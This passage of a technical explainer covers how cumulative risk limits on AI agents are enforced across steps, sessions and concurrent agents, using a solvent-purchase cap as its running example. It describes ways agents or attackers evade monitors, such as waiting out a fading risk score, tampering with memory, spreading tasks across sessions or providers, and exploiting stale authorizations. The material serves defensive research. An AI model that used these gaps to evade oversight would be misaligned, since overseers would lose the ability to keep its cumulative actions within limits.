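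The IAEA's planning also involves a trade-off between delay and false alarms. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group in 1977 proposed a set of values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The group offered them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

### When the risk itself adds up

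Risk can accumulate over many steps, just as volume or mass can. If every step has an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This first exceeds 50% at the 14th step, reaching 51%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that obeys its rules with probability 0.99 at each step. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of obeying them throughout. If a recovery mechanism corrects 95% of violations in time, the chance that it corrects all of them in time over those 100 steps is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%.

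With recovery, the probability still decays exponentially, but about 20 times more slowly, and reaches 37% after 2,000 steps. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear formula is only a lower bound. Recovery helps only with violations that can be corrected, such as an unprofessional tone, and Bhardwaj doesn't apply it to rules that must never be broken.

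The lower bound comes from the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To keep the total risk to 1% over 10,000 steps, it is enough to keep the risk of each step to 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. To be 95% confident from testing that the risk is this low, engineers would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure.

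A common shortcut is to combine two guards. If each misses one violation in 1,000, and they miss independently, both miss only one in a million. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this kind of independence assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Two guards with that much overlap would both miss about 950 violations in a million. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

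Correlation has the opposite effect when every step has to succeed. Correlated failures tend to occur in the same runs, so more runs have no failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that for two components correlated in this way, multiplying the success rates underestimates the chance that both succeed.

### Spending from a risk budget

Dividing the allowance equally is wasteful if some steps are riskier than others. With a *risk budget*, the check adds each action's estimated risk to a running total and blocks any action that would take the total over the budget. Suppose the laboratory accepts a 1% risk of a spill over a project, and the risk is 0.1% for an ordinary delivery and 0.4% for a delivery at night. The agent may arrange ten ordinary deliveries, or two at night and two ordinary ones.

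This is Sootla and colleagues' remaining safety budget, measured in probability. The guarantee covers the whole project if each charge is at least the probability of a spill at that step, given everything that has happened so far. The probability of a spill is then at most the expected total of the charges, and the check keeps the actual total at or below 1% in every run. This holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if it responds to earlier events.

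To guarantee the limit, the budget check blocks some plans that would meet it. In the earlier example where a coin toss selects the supplier, the check blocks the shortcut with both suppliers, although an agent that took it with only one of them would meet the 50% limit. The check must also reserve enough of the budget for risks that remain after the agent stops, such as those from vans already on the road. If all the charges are ten times too low, the real limit is 10% instead of 1%.

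Kaptein and colleagues propose a risk budget that limits expected violations across an organisation's whole fleet of agents. With a budget of 0.1, the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. But this doesn't limit the total over a fixed period. If the fleet finishes one set of tasks a day and uses the whole budget each time, the organisation can expect 36.5 rule-breaking tasks a year. To limit the yearly number, it needs a running total that neither resets nor lets past risk fade over time.

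### Bounding the risk over a whole run

Risk counted against a risk budget stays counted, even though the situation may become safe again. For example, a nearly full solvent store is no longer dangerous once staff have used some of the solvent. A *stochastic barrier certificate* accounts for this by giving each state a number, *V*, that reflects how dangerous it is. *V* is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state.

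Suppose that, from every safe state, the expected value of *V* after the next step is no higher than its current value. Until the system becomes unsafe, *V* is then a *supermartingale*, which *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) describes as a process that does not increase on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *V*. This is because, if the process is stopped as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of *V* is still no higher than at the start. *V* is at least 1 at the end of every unsafe run, so the share of unsafe runs can't exceed the starting value.

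Suppose the solvent comes in 10-litre drums. Each day, a drum arrives with probability 1/3. Otherwise, staff use one if any are left. The eleventh drum breaks the limit, so a suitable function is *V* = 2^(*n* − 11), where *n* is the number of drums, because it equals 1 at eleven drums. Between one and ten drums, *V* doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, so its expected value stays the same.

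In an empty store, however, *V* can't fall, and its expected value rises by 1/6,144. For such cases, researchers let the expected value rise by up to a constant *c* at each step. The probability of a violation within *T* steps is then at most *V*₀ + *cT*, where *V*₀ is the starting value. If the store starts empty, this gives 1/2,048 + 365/6,144, or about 6%, for one year. The true probability is just under 3%. A union bound that used the worst day's risk would reach 100% after three days, because a store with ten drums has a one-in-three chance of breaking the limit the next day.

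The bound grows every day and reaches 100% after about 17 years. This is reasonable because in this model an unlucky run of deliveries will eventually fill the store.

A per-step check can enforce the same condition on an agent. It calculates the expected value of *V* after each proposed action and blocks the action if that value exceeds the current *V* by more than *c*. The bound then holds regardless of why the agent chose its actions, as long as some action is always permitted and the world model's probabilities are correct.

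According to *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025), researchers extended barrier certificates to random systems in 2007, and Steinhardt and Tedrake added the version with a constant *c* in 2012. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that the method is appealing because it bounds the risk without the exhaustive computation that an exact answer needs.

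Finding *V* is still difficult, but *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists if a system meets its safety requirement with some margin. The proof covers continuous-time systems over a fixed period. It requires random disturbances in every direction and requires the safe set to have a sufficiently smooth boundary.

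### Drift bounds for AI agents

Bhardwaj also proves a bound on drift for language-model agents. The drift score, *D*, runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures. One is the weighted share of rules that the agent is currently breaking. The other is the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and its mix in a reference session where it behaved well, so the baseline is fixed. The theorem assumes that the score follows this equation:

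d*D* = (α − γ*D*) d*t* + σ d*W*

Here α is the rate at which the agent naturally drifts, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ d*W* is random noise. In the long run, the average score is α/γ, which is 0.2 when α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1. If σ is 0.05, the probability that the score exceeds 0.5 at any given moment is at most 2.7%.

The mathematics is standard, but the guarantee depends on the equation, which already assumes a correction that grows in proportion to the drift and never weakens. The theorem gives the level at which such a process settles. Bhardwaj emphasises that the average stays below 1 whenever γ exceeds α, but the score can't exceed 1 by definition, so this condition guarantees very little. The 2.7% figure also applies only to a single moment. A process that follows this equation for long enough will eventually cross any level, so a guarantee for a whole session would need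 something like the supermartingale bound.

In an experiment with seven models and six-turn sessions, the average drift score under contracts was between 0.07 and 0.15. Bhardwaj reports that drift stayed below 0.27 in longer sessions. The six-turn experiment gives no drift scores for agents without contracts, so it can't show how much the contracts reduced drift.

The drift score can also stay low while a total grows. Suppose the agent ordered 10 litres of solvent a week in the reference session and staff used all of it. If the staff later stop using solvent and the agent keeps ordering it, the agent's mix of actions still matches the reference. Unless one of the rules limits the stock, the drift score stays at 0 while the store fills up.

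## Keeping the count across sessions and across agents

A cap on total purchases works only if the running total is complete whenever a check uses it. Even if every order enters the total correctly, a cap of 100 litres can fail in three ways:

- If the total returns to zero in each new session, an agent can order 100 litres per session.
- If the total fades by 10% a week, an agent that orders 10 litres a week never reaches the cap. The faded total approaches 100 litres but stays below it, while actual purchases reach 520 litres in a year.
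- If two agents read a total of 90 litres at the same moment, each may order another 10, and purchases reach 110.

### Resets

Many guards on AI agents judge each message without memory of earlier sessions or other agents, according to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026). This makes the memory attacks mentioned earlier possible.

Even a short record of earlier steps helps a monitor catch unsafe behavior. *NEXUS* (2026) reports a test of a monitor for tool-using agents on 120 sequences of steps, 95 of which became unsafe at some point. The monitor caught none of the 95 when it judged each step alone. With a record of exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on the 25 harmless sequences, though the researchers had written all the sequences themselves.

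A record of one session still disappears when the session ends. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues study agents that work unattended for many rounds. In each round, the agent picks up new work, carries it out, checks the result and saves notes for later.

Wu and colleagues prove that if a monitor's inputs over all rounds, taken together, have the same probability distribution in harmful and harmless runs, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however capable it is. The alarm depends only on those inputs, so it is equally likely in both cases. If such a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs, it also raises an alarm in 90% of harmless ones.

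For example, suppose an agent orders 10 litres of solvent in each of eleven sessions, and a monitor sees only the order forms. The store stays within its limit if staff use the solvent as it arrives, but ends up over the limit, with 110 litres, if nobody uses any. The forms are identical in both cases, so keeping them for longer would not help, but a reading from the store's level sensor would. In general, if some outside evidence appears in every harmful run and in no harmless one, a monitor that checks for that evidence makes no errors. To prevent the harm, it must check before the harmful action.

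The assumption is strong, and resets alone don't guarantee it. It covers all the rounds jointly, including any old notes that the monitor sees the agent recall. Under a lifetime cap of ten orders, harmful runs contain an eleventh order and harmless ones don't, so a monitor that kept count could tell them apart. One of Wu and colleagues' test attacks spreads material over several rounds, but they do not claim that even this attack meets the assumption.

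### Scores that fade

Some monitors carry a risk score from round to round but let it fade, so that an old suspicion doesn't restrict the agent forever. In Wu and colleagues' version, the score Ξ is the larger of the new evidence *r* and the faded old score:

Ξᵢ = max(*r*ᵢ, γΞᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the system blocks risky work while the score is at least 0.5, and the discount γ is 0.7. New evidence raises the score to 0.8, and then nothing suspicious happens. The score falls to 0.56 after one round, so the block remains, and to 0.392 after two, which ends the block.

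For evidence ρ and threshold θ, the wait in rounds is log(ρ/θ)/log(1/γ), rounded down, plus 1. In the first example the fraction is about 1.3, so the wait is two rounds. A discount of 0.99 lengthens it to 47 rounds, but the wait does not depend on how long the agent will keep running. An attacker who can wait 47 rounds can therefore act during the rest of the run. If the evidence is below θ/γ, or about 0.71 in the first example, the block ends after one round, just as if the score had been reset.

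Dropping old events from a running total is sometimes correct. A cap on purchases in any 30-day period excludes older orders because the rule permits new ones in their place. That reason doesn't justify letting a risk score fade while the danger remains, such as when someone has tampered with the agent's memory and nobody has repaired it.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is a *latch*, which permanently sets γ to 1 after certain events, such as the forging of information about a task's origin, tampering with stored memory, or the return of rejected work without new authorisation. A fixed rule detects each one. A high score, an action's importance or a reviewer's uncertainty never triggers the latch on its own, so legitimately deleting many files doesn't restrict later work. However, an attacker who avoids the listed events can still wait for the score to fade.

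### LoopHarness

Wu and colleagues built the latch into a system called LoopHarness, which surrounds an agent's ordinary safeguards. LoopHarness also screens new work, protects the agent's stored memory, reviews the outcome of each round and stops the agent when certain budgets run out. Cryptographic codes on the saved counters let the system detect attempts to alter them. If it restores an earlier version of the memory, it keeps the current counters.

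The researchers bound the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, by

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/δ

Here *B* is the number of suspicious actions the budget allows, *m* is the maximum number of irreversible actions possible in one round, and δ is the lowest probability that the reviewer detects an unauthorised action that the fixed rules miss. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 8, however many rounds the agent runs.

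The first part, *B* + *m* − 1, covers actions that the fixed rules recognise as unauthorised. When the system last lets the agent continue, the counter is at most *B* − 1, and at most *m* more actions can follow before the next test. The second part covers actions that pass the rules. The reviewer needs at most 1/δ rounds on average to detect one, and each round contains at most *m* actions.

The proof makes three assumptions:

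- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and no round contains more than *m*.
- Whatever has happened before, the reviewer detects a round with a hidden unauthorised action with probability at least δ, and a detection stops the agent.
- The counter of suspicious actions never goes down.

Engineers can build a system to satisfy the first and third assumptions, but the second is an empirical claim about a language model. If δ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bound in the example rises from 8 to 24. The researchers tried 18 variants of an adaptive attack, and the system countered at least 51% of the attempts in each. They point out that this figure doesn't estimate δ, because it covers all attempts and not only hidden unauthorised actions. The first part of the bound doesn't require an estimate of δ and holds even if the reviewing model helps the attacker.

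In the main experiment, each run was a queue of ten tasks from an existing safety benchmark. The attacks exploited what carries over between rounds, such as stored memory, earlier refusals and a fading score. They succeeded in 0.1% of runs against LoopHarness and in 88.4% to 97.6% against the baselines, which included ordinary safeguards with and without a fading score. In harmless runs, the agent completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4% with no safeguards.

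The test favoured LoopHarness, because the researchers aimed each of the five types of attack at one of its five components, and the baselines mostly had no equivalent. The researchers also used only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles. On held-out tasks with more conventional attacks, the ordinary safeguards alone let 6.2% of attacks succeed within ten rounds, and the rate was the same after twenty. LoopHarness let none succeed.

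A separate comparison changed only the score and used the numbers from the example above. With a fading score, no attacks succeeded after a wait of one round, but 97% succeeded after a wait of two. With the latch, none succeeded after waits of one, two or four rounds.

The latch also gives an attacker a way to stop the agent from working. In one test, the attacker tried only to trigger it. LoopHarness had no procedure for clearing the latch, and no run completed all its tasks, while the agent with ordinary safeguards completed all of its tasks in every run. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a system needs an authenticated way to clear a latch for a specific purpose. In the laboratory, a safety officer could investigate the cause and sign a release. The release should lift the suspicion without changing the total purchased, because the laboratory still has the solvent.

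### Several agents and one total

A total that never resets or fades can still fail when several agents use it at once. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) describe a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. The check reads 9 for both requests and approves both, so the day's total reaches 11. The transfers come from different accounts, so a system that looks only for conflicting changes to an account finds none.

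Peng and Wu call this *stale authorization*: the system acts on a permission after the state that justified it has changed. Human approval makes the gap between permission and action longer. A manager may approve an order while the store has room for it, and another agent may fill that room before the order goes out.

Their standard of correctness is *policy-state serializability*. Overlapping actions must have the same results as if they had run one at a time in some order. In that order, the rule must permit each allowed action given the state just before it, and refused actions must have no effect. If one action finished before another began, it must also come before the other in that order. No order permits both transfers in the example, because 10 credits would already have been spent before the second.

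To meet this standard, Peng and Wu built MasuGate. The service that holds the shared data declares which totals each rule reads and each action changes. MasuGate checks the rule and protects those totals until the action takes effect. Peng and Wu prove this is enough if the declarations are complete and every change to the totals goes through the system. Someone who edits the database directly can still break the limit.

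In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through without coordination, compared with exactly 50 under either MasuGate or a single lock on the whole system.

Unlike a single lock, MasuGate lets unrelated work continue. With 16 separate budgets and no added processing time, it handled about 89 transfers a second, 13% fewer than the single lock. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86 a second and the single lock 53. Programmers can get similar speed and safety by writing the rule into the database code, but they must edit that code whenever the rule changes.

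### Locking, rechecking and reserving

The choice of method matters most when a person needs time to decide. Suppose there are 80 litres of solvent in the store and in transit, and a manager is considering an order for 20 more. The check can lock every total, or only the solvent total, until the manager decides. It can let all work continue and recheck the limit after the approval. It can also reserve the 20 litres by adding a variable *r* for reserved amounts, so that a new order must satisfy *s* + *t* + *r* + *q* ≤ 100.

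Peng and Wu compared these methods in a test where approval was delayed by one second and other transfers competed with the pending ones for the same budgets.

| Method | Effect on other orders | Approvals invalidated | Unrelated work done during the delay, 8 teams | Same, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | All wait | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck after approval | None wait | 100% | 100% | 18% |
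| Lock one total | Orders under the same limit wait | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the amount | Orders that no longer fit fail at once | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

All four methods enforce the limit. Rechecking wastes the manager's time if another order takes the room first, which happened to every approval in this test. Reserving suits quantities such as litres or money, but a reservation that nobody uses or cancels blocks other orders. Peng and Wu attribute the low figures for 64 teams partly to queues in their prototype.

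They also ran 256 scripted purchasing tasks, without a language model, under limits on daily cost, team budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit let about 72 purchases through on average, of which 59 were valid. Its built-in cost guard kept purchases within the daily cost limit, but its decisions about team budgets and stock became outdated. MasuGate let about 71 through, and all were valid.

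Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about three agent products. In twelve cases the approval had never covered the action the agent took, and in five the approval remained in force after the relevant facts changed. Sometimes one service holds the approval and another holds the stock figure, and checking each separately can also fail. Suppose one approval is still valid but relies on an old stock figure, and another relies on today's figure but has been revoked. A check that requires only some valid approval and some current figure would pass, even though no valid approval covers an order at today's stock level.

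In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that covers only the exact action and expires. The service that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same step. Compared with a simpler direct check, the method added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

### Dividing a budget in advance

Agents at different sites may not be able to check a shared total before every action. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) proves that sites can keep a rule without coordinating if and only if combining any two acceptable states they reach separately gives another acceptable state. A maximum on a growing total does not meet this condition. Suppose the maximum is 100 litres and the shared total is 80. If two sites each add 20, each calculates a total of 100, but the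 combined total is 120. A minimum on the same total does meet the condition, because further purchases can only raise the total.

The sites can still work separately if they divide the remaining room beforehand. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, treat that room as a set of rights. With 70 litres in store and a cap of 100, three sites could each receive the right to buy 10 litres. A site that needs more requests a transfer from another site. Each site records exactly which rights it has spent or given away, so it may underestimate what it has left but can't overestimate it.

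They tested this on data centres in the United States and Europe. Most operations were fast because they needed only local information. Occasionally a centre had to request more rights, which caused delays, and this happened more often near the limit. When clients instead read a shared count and then acted on it, they exceeded the limit, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The method's weakness is that while a site is out of contact, nobody else can use its rights, even if the site doesn't need them.

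Dividing a budget can also leave every share too small. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of language-model agents overspending and reproduced a common cause with three agents. Each agent had one call to make, which the system estimated at 31 units but which used 23.

| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
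| Shared total with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The unlocked total overspent in all 30 trials. Equal shares of 20 units prevented overspending but allowed no calls, because the estimate for each call was larger than a share. The locked total allowed one call. A second would have fitted if its agent had tried again after the first had finished, because the 23 units used by the first call plus the 31 estimated for the second come to 54. Better estimates would reduce the amount reserved but not used. Khan's default estimator set aside four to six times the actual cost.

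*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a coordinator keeps 10% to 15% of the budget in reserve, divides the rest, and returns unused amounts to a common pool. In 50 trials with three agents, the shares never added up to more than the budget. But one agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it, because the system could count a call's tokens only after the call. Solvent orders avoid this problem because their size is known in advance.

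Refunding the allowance for an action that seems to have failed also needs care. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how two agents can carry out three actions on a budget for two. In the solvent example, suppose agents A and B may each order one drum, and B orders its drum. A sends its order too, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A's order failed and gives A's allowance to B, which orders again. The supplier then delivers three drums.

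Under their rule, an order stays on the account until the supplier confirms the outcome or proves that it will never deliver, however long that takes. If nobody ever learns what happened, that part of the budget is lost for good, but the limit still holds. Zhu and Wang also warn against counting an allowance twice when it reaches the same agent by two routes. If two coordinators each pass on the same 10-litre allowance, the agent may still order only 10 litres.

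### Who should hold the count

The system that keeps a shared total should be able to block every action that adds to it. In Zhu and Wang's design, agents can ask to spend, but only trusted software outside the agents can issue, charge or refund an allowance. If a hundred copies of a model all order solvent for one laboratory, the laboratory's purchasing system is the natural place to keep the total. Telling each copy the remaining budget may help it plan, but that figure is out of date as soon as another copy places an order.

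A laboratory's own count can control a careless agent, but not a laboratory that wants to evade the limit. In that case, the count has to be kept by someone the laboratory doesn't control. A supplier can do this for its own sales if it can tell which accounts belong to the same buyer. But four suppliers that each enforce a cap of 100 litres could still sell one buyer 400 litres in total.

A regulator could run a common register that every supplier must consult before a sale. It could also divide the 100-litre allowance and let the buyer purchase up to 25 litres from each supplier. The suppliers would then not need to communicate, but a buyer who prefers one of them could buy only a quarter of the allowance there. A 100-litre permit that works at any supplier does require communication. Zhu and Wang prove more generally that if two sites can't communicate and both are free to use the same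 unallocated unit, both might use it.

A common register can compromise privacy by revealing what each buyer is working on. To limit this, it could store only a total for each licence number and return only yes or no to each supplier. Even then, a supplier that receives a no learns that the buyer has nearly reached the limit. The licence number can hide the buyer's name, but the buyer must use the same number with every supplier so that the register can add up the purchases.

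Competition is another obstacle, because a supplier that sees a customer's total can work out how much the customer buys from rival suppliers. Competition law in many countries restricts sharing such information. An independent register avoids most of this problem, but somebody has to pay for it and compel every supplier to take part.

Keeping a shared count across AI companies would be harder still. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers sent their small tasks through one company's tool. If they had spread the tasks over several companies' models, each company would have seen only some of them. To connect the tasks, the companies would have to match users across their services and share information about private conversations. They would also have to agree on how to combine their findings, because requests to a language model can't be added up the way litres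 of solvent can.

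## When the tracked state is wrong or incomplete

A register that covers every agent and every supplier can still give the wrong total. Four different faults can cause this:

- A measurement is slightly off. The scale reads 9.9 litres for a drum that holds 10.
- A variable is hidden. Staff take solvent without recording it, so nobody knows the exact stock.
- The model omits a route to harm. The agent buys a substitute that isn't on the list of restricted chemicals.
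- A category is too coarse. The record counts drums, but a drum can hold 10 or 20 litres, so eight drums may mean 80 litres or 160.

### How measurement errors add up

Suppose the check calculates the stock by adding deliveries and subtracting withdrawals. It has recorded 1,000 transactions of 1 litre each, and each measurement is accurate to within 0.01 litre.

If the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01 litre, they mostly cancel. Over 1,000 transactions, their variances add up to 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1, so the standard deviation of the total error is √0.1, or about 0.3 litre. But if every delivery contains 0.01 litre more than recorded, and every withdrawal 0.01 litre less, the errors add up and the store holds 10 litres more than recorded. After 4,000 transactions, the standard deviation of the random error has only doubled, to about 0.6 litre, while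 the bias has reached 40 litres.

The guarantee still holds if the check applies the cap to an upper bound on the stock. If *ŝ* is the recorded stock and *e* is the largest possible error in it, a new order of *q* litres must satisfy *ŝ* + *q* + *e* ≤ 100. If the laboratory knows only that each transaction adds an error of at most 0.01 litre, *e* is 10 litres after 1,000 transactions, so the recorded stock may not go above 90 litres. After 10,000 transactions *e* is 100 litres, and the check must refuse every order even if the record shows an empty store.

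A laboratory that can show its errors are independent needs much less margin. After 1,000 transactions, three standard deviations of the accumulated error come to just under 1 litre. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that the true stock exceeds the tracked stock by more than this at any one moment is about 0.1%. This saves 9 litres of margin, but only if the errors are independent, and those from a badly calibrated scale are not.

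A stocktake also recovers margin. If staff measure the whole store to within half a litre after every 100 transactions, *e* never exceeds 1.5 litres. A stocktake can't correct a lifetime total of purchases, because most of the solvent is no longer there to measure. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when robots estimate their position from cameras and motion sensors, their error also grows between updates from global positioning, and can make a safety guarantee meaningless unless the controller allows for it.

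### Barrier functions with an error allowance

Barrier functions can use the same kind of margin. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that if a controller keeps the estimated state inside a suitably smaller set, the true state stays inside the safe set.

Some earlier methods need a known limit on the error in the state estimate before engineers can build the controller. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) removes that requirement. It treats an error in the estimate as an error in the controller's input and adds a margin to the barrier condition to absorb it.

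In the solvent example with α = 0.1, the ordinary filter permits an inflow of 0.1 × (100 − *x̂*) litres a day, where *x̂* is the estimated stock. If the true stock is 5 litres higher, the filter permits half a litre a day too much. Subtracting half a litre a day from the permitted inflow fixes this, and is equivalent to lowering the cap to 95 litres. If the error is actually 8 litres, the corrected filter permits 0.1 × (103 − *x*) litres a day, where *x* is the true stock, so the stock can exceed the 100-litre cap but cannot pass 103 litres.

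In general, the allowance is γ₁*y* + γ₂*y*², where *y* measures how strongly the input affects *h*. The first term preserves the original safe set for input errors up to γ₁. For a larger error *d*, and with α constant, the second term keeps *h* at or above −(*d* − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). With γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = 0.2, the formula gives a possible excess of 3.1 litres in the example, close to the true 3. Engineers need to know the error's size only to calculate which guarantee they have. Such a barrier exists whenever an ordinary one does, but this result assumes no limits on the input, so it doesn't cover a laboratory with limited disposal capacity.

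Akella and Ames (2021), in *Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction*, calculate how large an unmodelled disturbance a finished controller can tolerate. They use the robustness of a temporal-logic rule, meaning the margin by which the system satisfies it. Suppose a fixed plan keeps a solvent store at least 5 litres below its cap for 30 days. For this simple case, their formula gives 5/30, so the plan can tolerate unreported additions of up to about 0.17 litres a day. In their test, a simulated Segway satisfied its rule in all 1,000 trials with random disturbances inside the calculated bound. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances beyond the bound, such as someone carrying a 10-litre drum into the solvent store.

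### Tracking every possible state

When a variable is hidden, a check can keep a set of all the values it might have. Suppose the store holds 40 litres, 20 more arrive, and staff take up to 15 without recording it. The stock is now between 45 and 60 litres. A crude sensor reads "high" at 50 litres or more. If it reads "high", the stock is between 50 and 60, and the agent may order up to 40 litres. If it reads "low", the stock is at most 49 in whole litres, and the agent may order up to 51.

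Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields on such sets, which they call *belief supports*. The shield permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it can still avoid a violation from the new set.

A set of possible states can be unsafe even if every state in it is safe. Suppose the store must hold between 2 and 100 litres, and after the agent acts each day, staff may use up to 2 litres or return up to 3. At 3 litres the agent has to order some solvent, and at 98 litres it has to dispose of some. If it can't tell whether the store holds 3 litres or 98, no action is safe, so it should have measured the store earlier. In one of Carr and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent had to escape from a robot it couldn't always see. When the shield ruled out two of its moves, the agent scanned the grid instead,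 which can shrink the set of places where the robot might be.

The shield needs only a list of possible events, not their probabilities, because the winning region doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, as *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) points out. The number of sets is a bigger obstacle, since a store with 101 possible stock levels has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ non-empty sets of levels. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) therefore calculates winning regions for several smaller models, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller shields that limit the size of the sets. For a simple cap, the check can store just the highest possible stock level.

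Carr and colleagues trained agents in six grid worlds. An average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation without a shield, and none did with one. Giving an agent the set of possible states without the shield wasn't enough to keep it safe, because the set describes the past and the agent still had to learn which actions lead to violations. In another test, the researchers removed the shield partway through training. Violations averaged 1,867 if they removed it suddenly and 27 if they phased it out.

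Tracking works only if some observation depends on the hidden variable. Otherwise Wu and colleagues' result applies, and no monitor can distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

### Error rates learned from data

Carr and colleagues' shield treats a state that has a 49% probability the same as one that has a 0.01% probability. If a sensor occasionally confuses almost any two states, the shield can rule out very few states and therefore blocks nearly every action.

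Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use error rates instead. One test case is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. They assume engineers know how the aircraft moves but have to estimate from labelled images how often the network mistakes one position for another. They calculate a confidence interval for each error rate, and the shield then tracks a range of probabilities for each state.

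A small example in their paper also fits the solvent store. Suppose the probability that the store has room for another drum is between 40% and 60%. A sensor reads "room" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if there is room, and 0.2 to 0.4 if there isn't. It now reads "room". In the worst case, the probability that there is room is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

In the best case it is 87%. A shield that requires at least 60% refuses the order, because it uses the worst case.

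The guarantee depends on the training data producing intervals that contain all the true error rates, which happens with probability at least λ. If they do, each permitted action is acceptable with probability at least β, and an acceptable action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. A run of *H* steps then stays safe with probability at least (βγ)^*H*. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, this bound is only 36%. Raising it to 99% requires a β of about 0.9995.

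If λ is 95%, as many as one dataset in 20 may produce an interval that misses the true rate. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the resulting shield, and the engineers cannot directly tell when this has happened. λ also accounts only for sampling error. If the camera lens gets dirty after the aircraft enters service, the true rates may move outside the intervals, however much data the engineers collected beforehand.

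The intervals remain valid when the agent changes its behaviour, because each rate applies to one true position, however often the aircraft visits it. In conformal methods, such as the one in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network returns a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this probability can become wrong if the agent's choices take it to different positions from those in the calibration data.

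With the interval shield at its safest setting, 25.5% of 200 simulated aircraft runs failed, and another 21.5% got stuck because the shield blocked every action. With a shield that used a single estimate for each error rate, 35.5% failed and 15.5% got stuck. Carr and colleagues' shield found no safe way to start and blocked almost every run. In a maze with 50 states and three possible observations, the interval shield cut failures from 16% to 6%, but increased the share of runs that got stuck from 52% to 80%. The method was too slow for the two larger test cases.

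### When a coarse model is still sound

An inaccurate model can still support a guarantee that a harmful quantity stays under a cap, but it must never underestimate an increase or overestimate a decrease. If staff report using 5 litres but may have left 2 of them on a bench, the model should subtract only 3.

Carr and colleagues prove more generally that a shield that avoids bad states in a conservative abstraction also avoids them in the real world, even if the abstraction includes events that never happen. The result doesn't extend to rules that also require the agent to reach a goal, because the shield might then rely on one of those events.

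When a category is coarse, the check should assume the largest value in that category. If each drum holds either 10 or 20 litres and the limit is 100 litres, the check should count every drum as 20 and allow five. Counting each as 15 would allow six, which could hold 120 litres. But if all the drums hold 10 litres, the agent can use only half the limit.

Dividing a continuous quantity into ranges creates the same problem. For a pole-balancing test, Scarbro and Mangal split each of four measurements into three ranges, giving 81 combinations. Their guarantee applies to this simplified model, and extending it to the real pole would require a separate bound on the error from the simplification.

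An unlisted substitute breaks the rule for soundness. Suppose the laboratory already has 100 litres by the earlier formula, which counts the solvent, goods in transit, one known substitute and a raw material. The agent then orders 30 litres of a degreaser that would serve the same purpose. The formula has no term for degreaser, so the check still calculates 100 litres and permits the order, although the true total is 130. This happens even though every number in the account is exact. A margin of 10 litres for measurement errors wouldn't help, because nothing limits how much degreaser the agent may buy.

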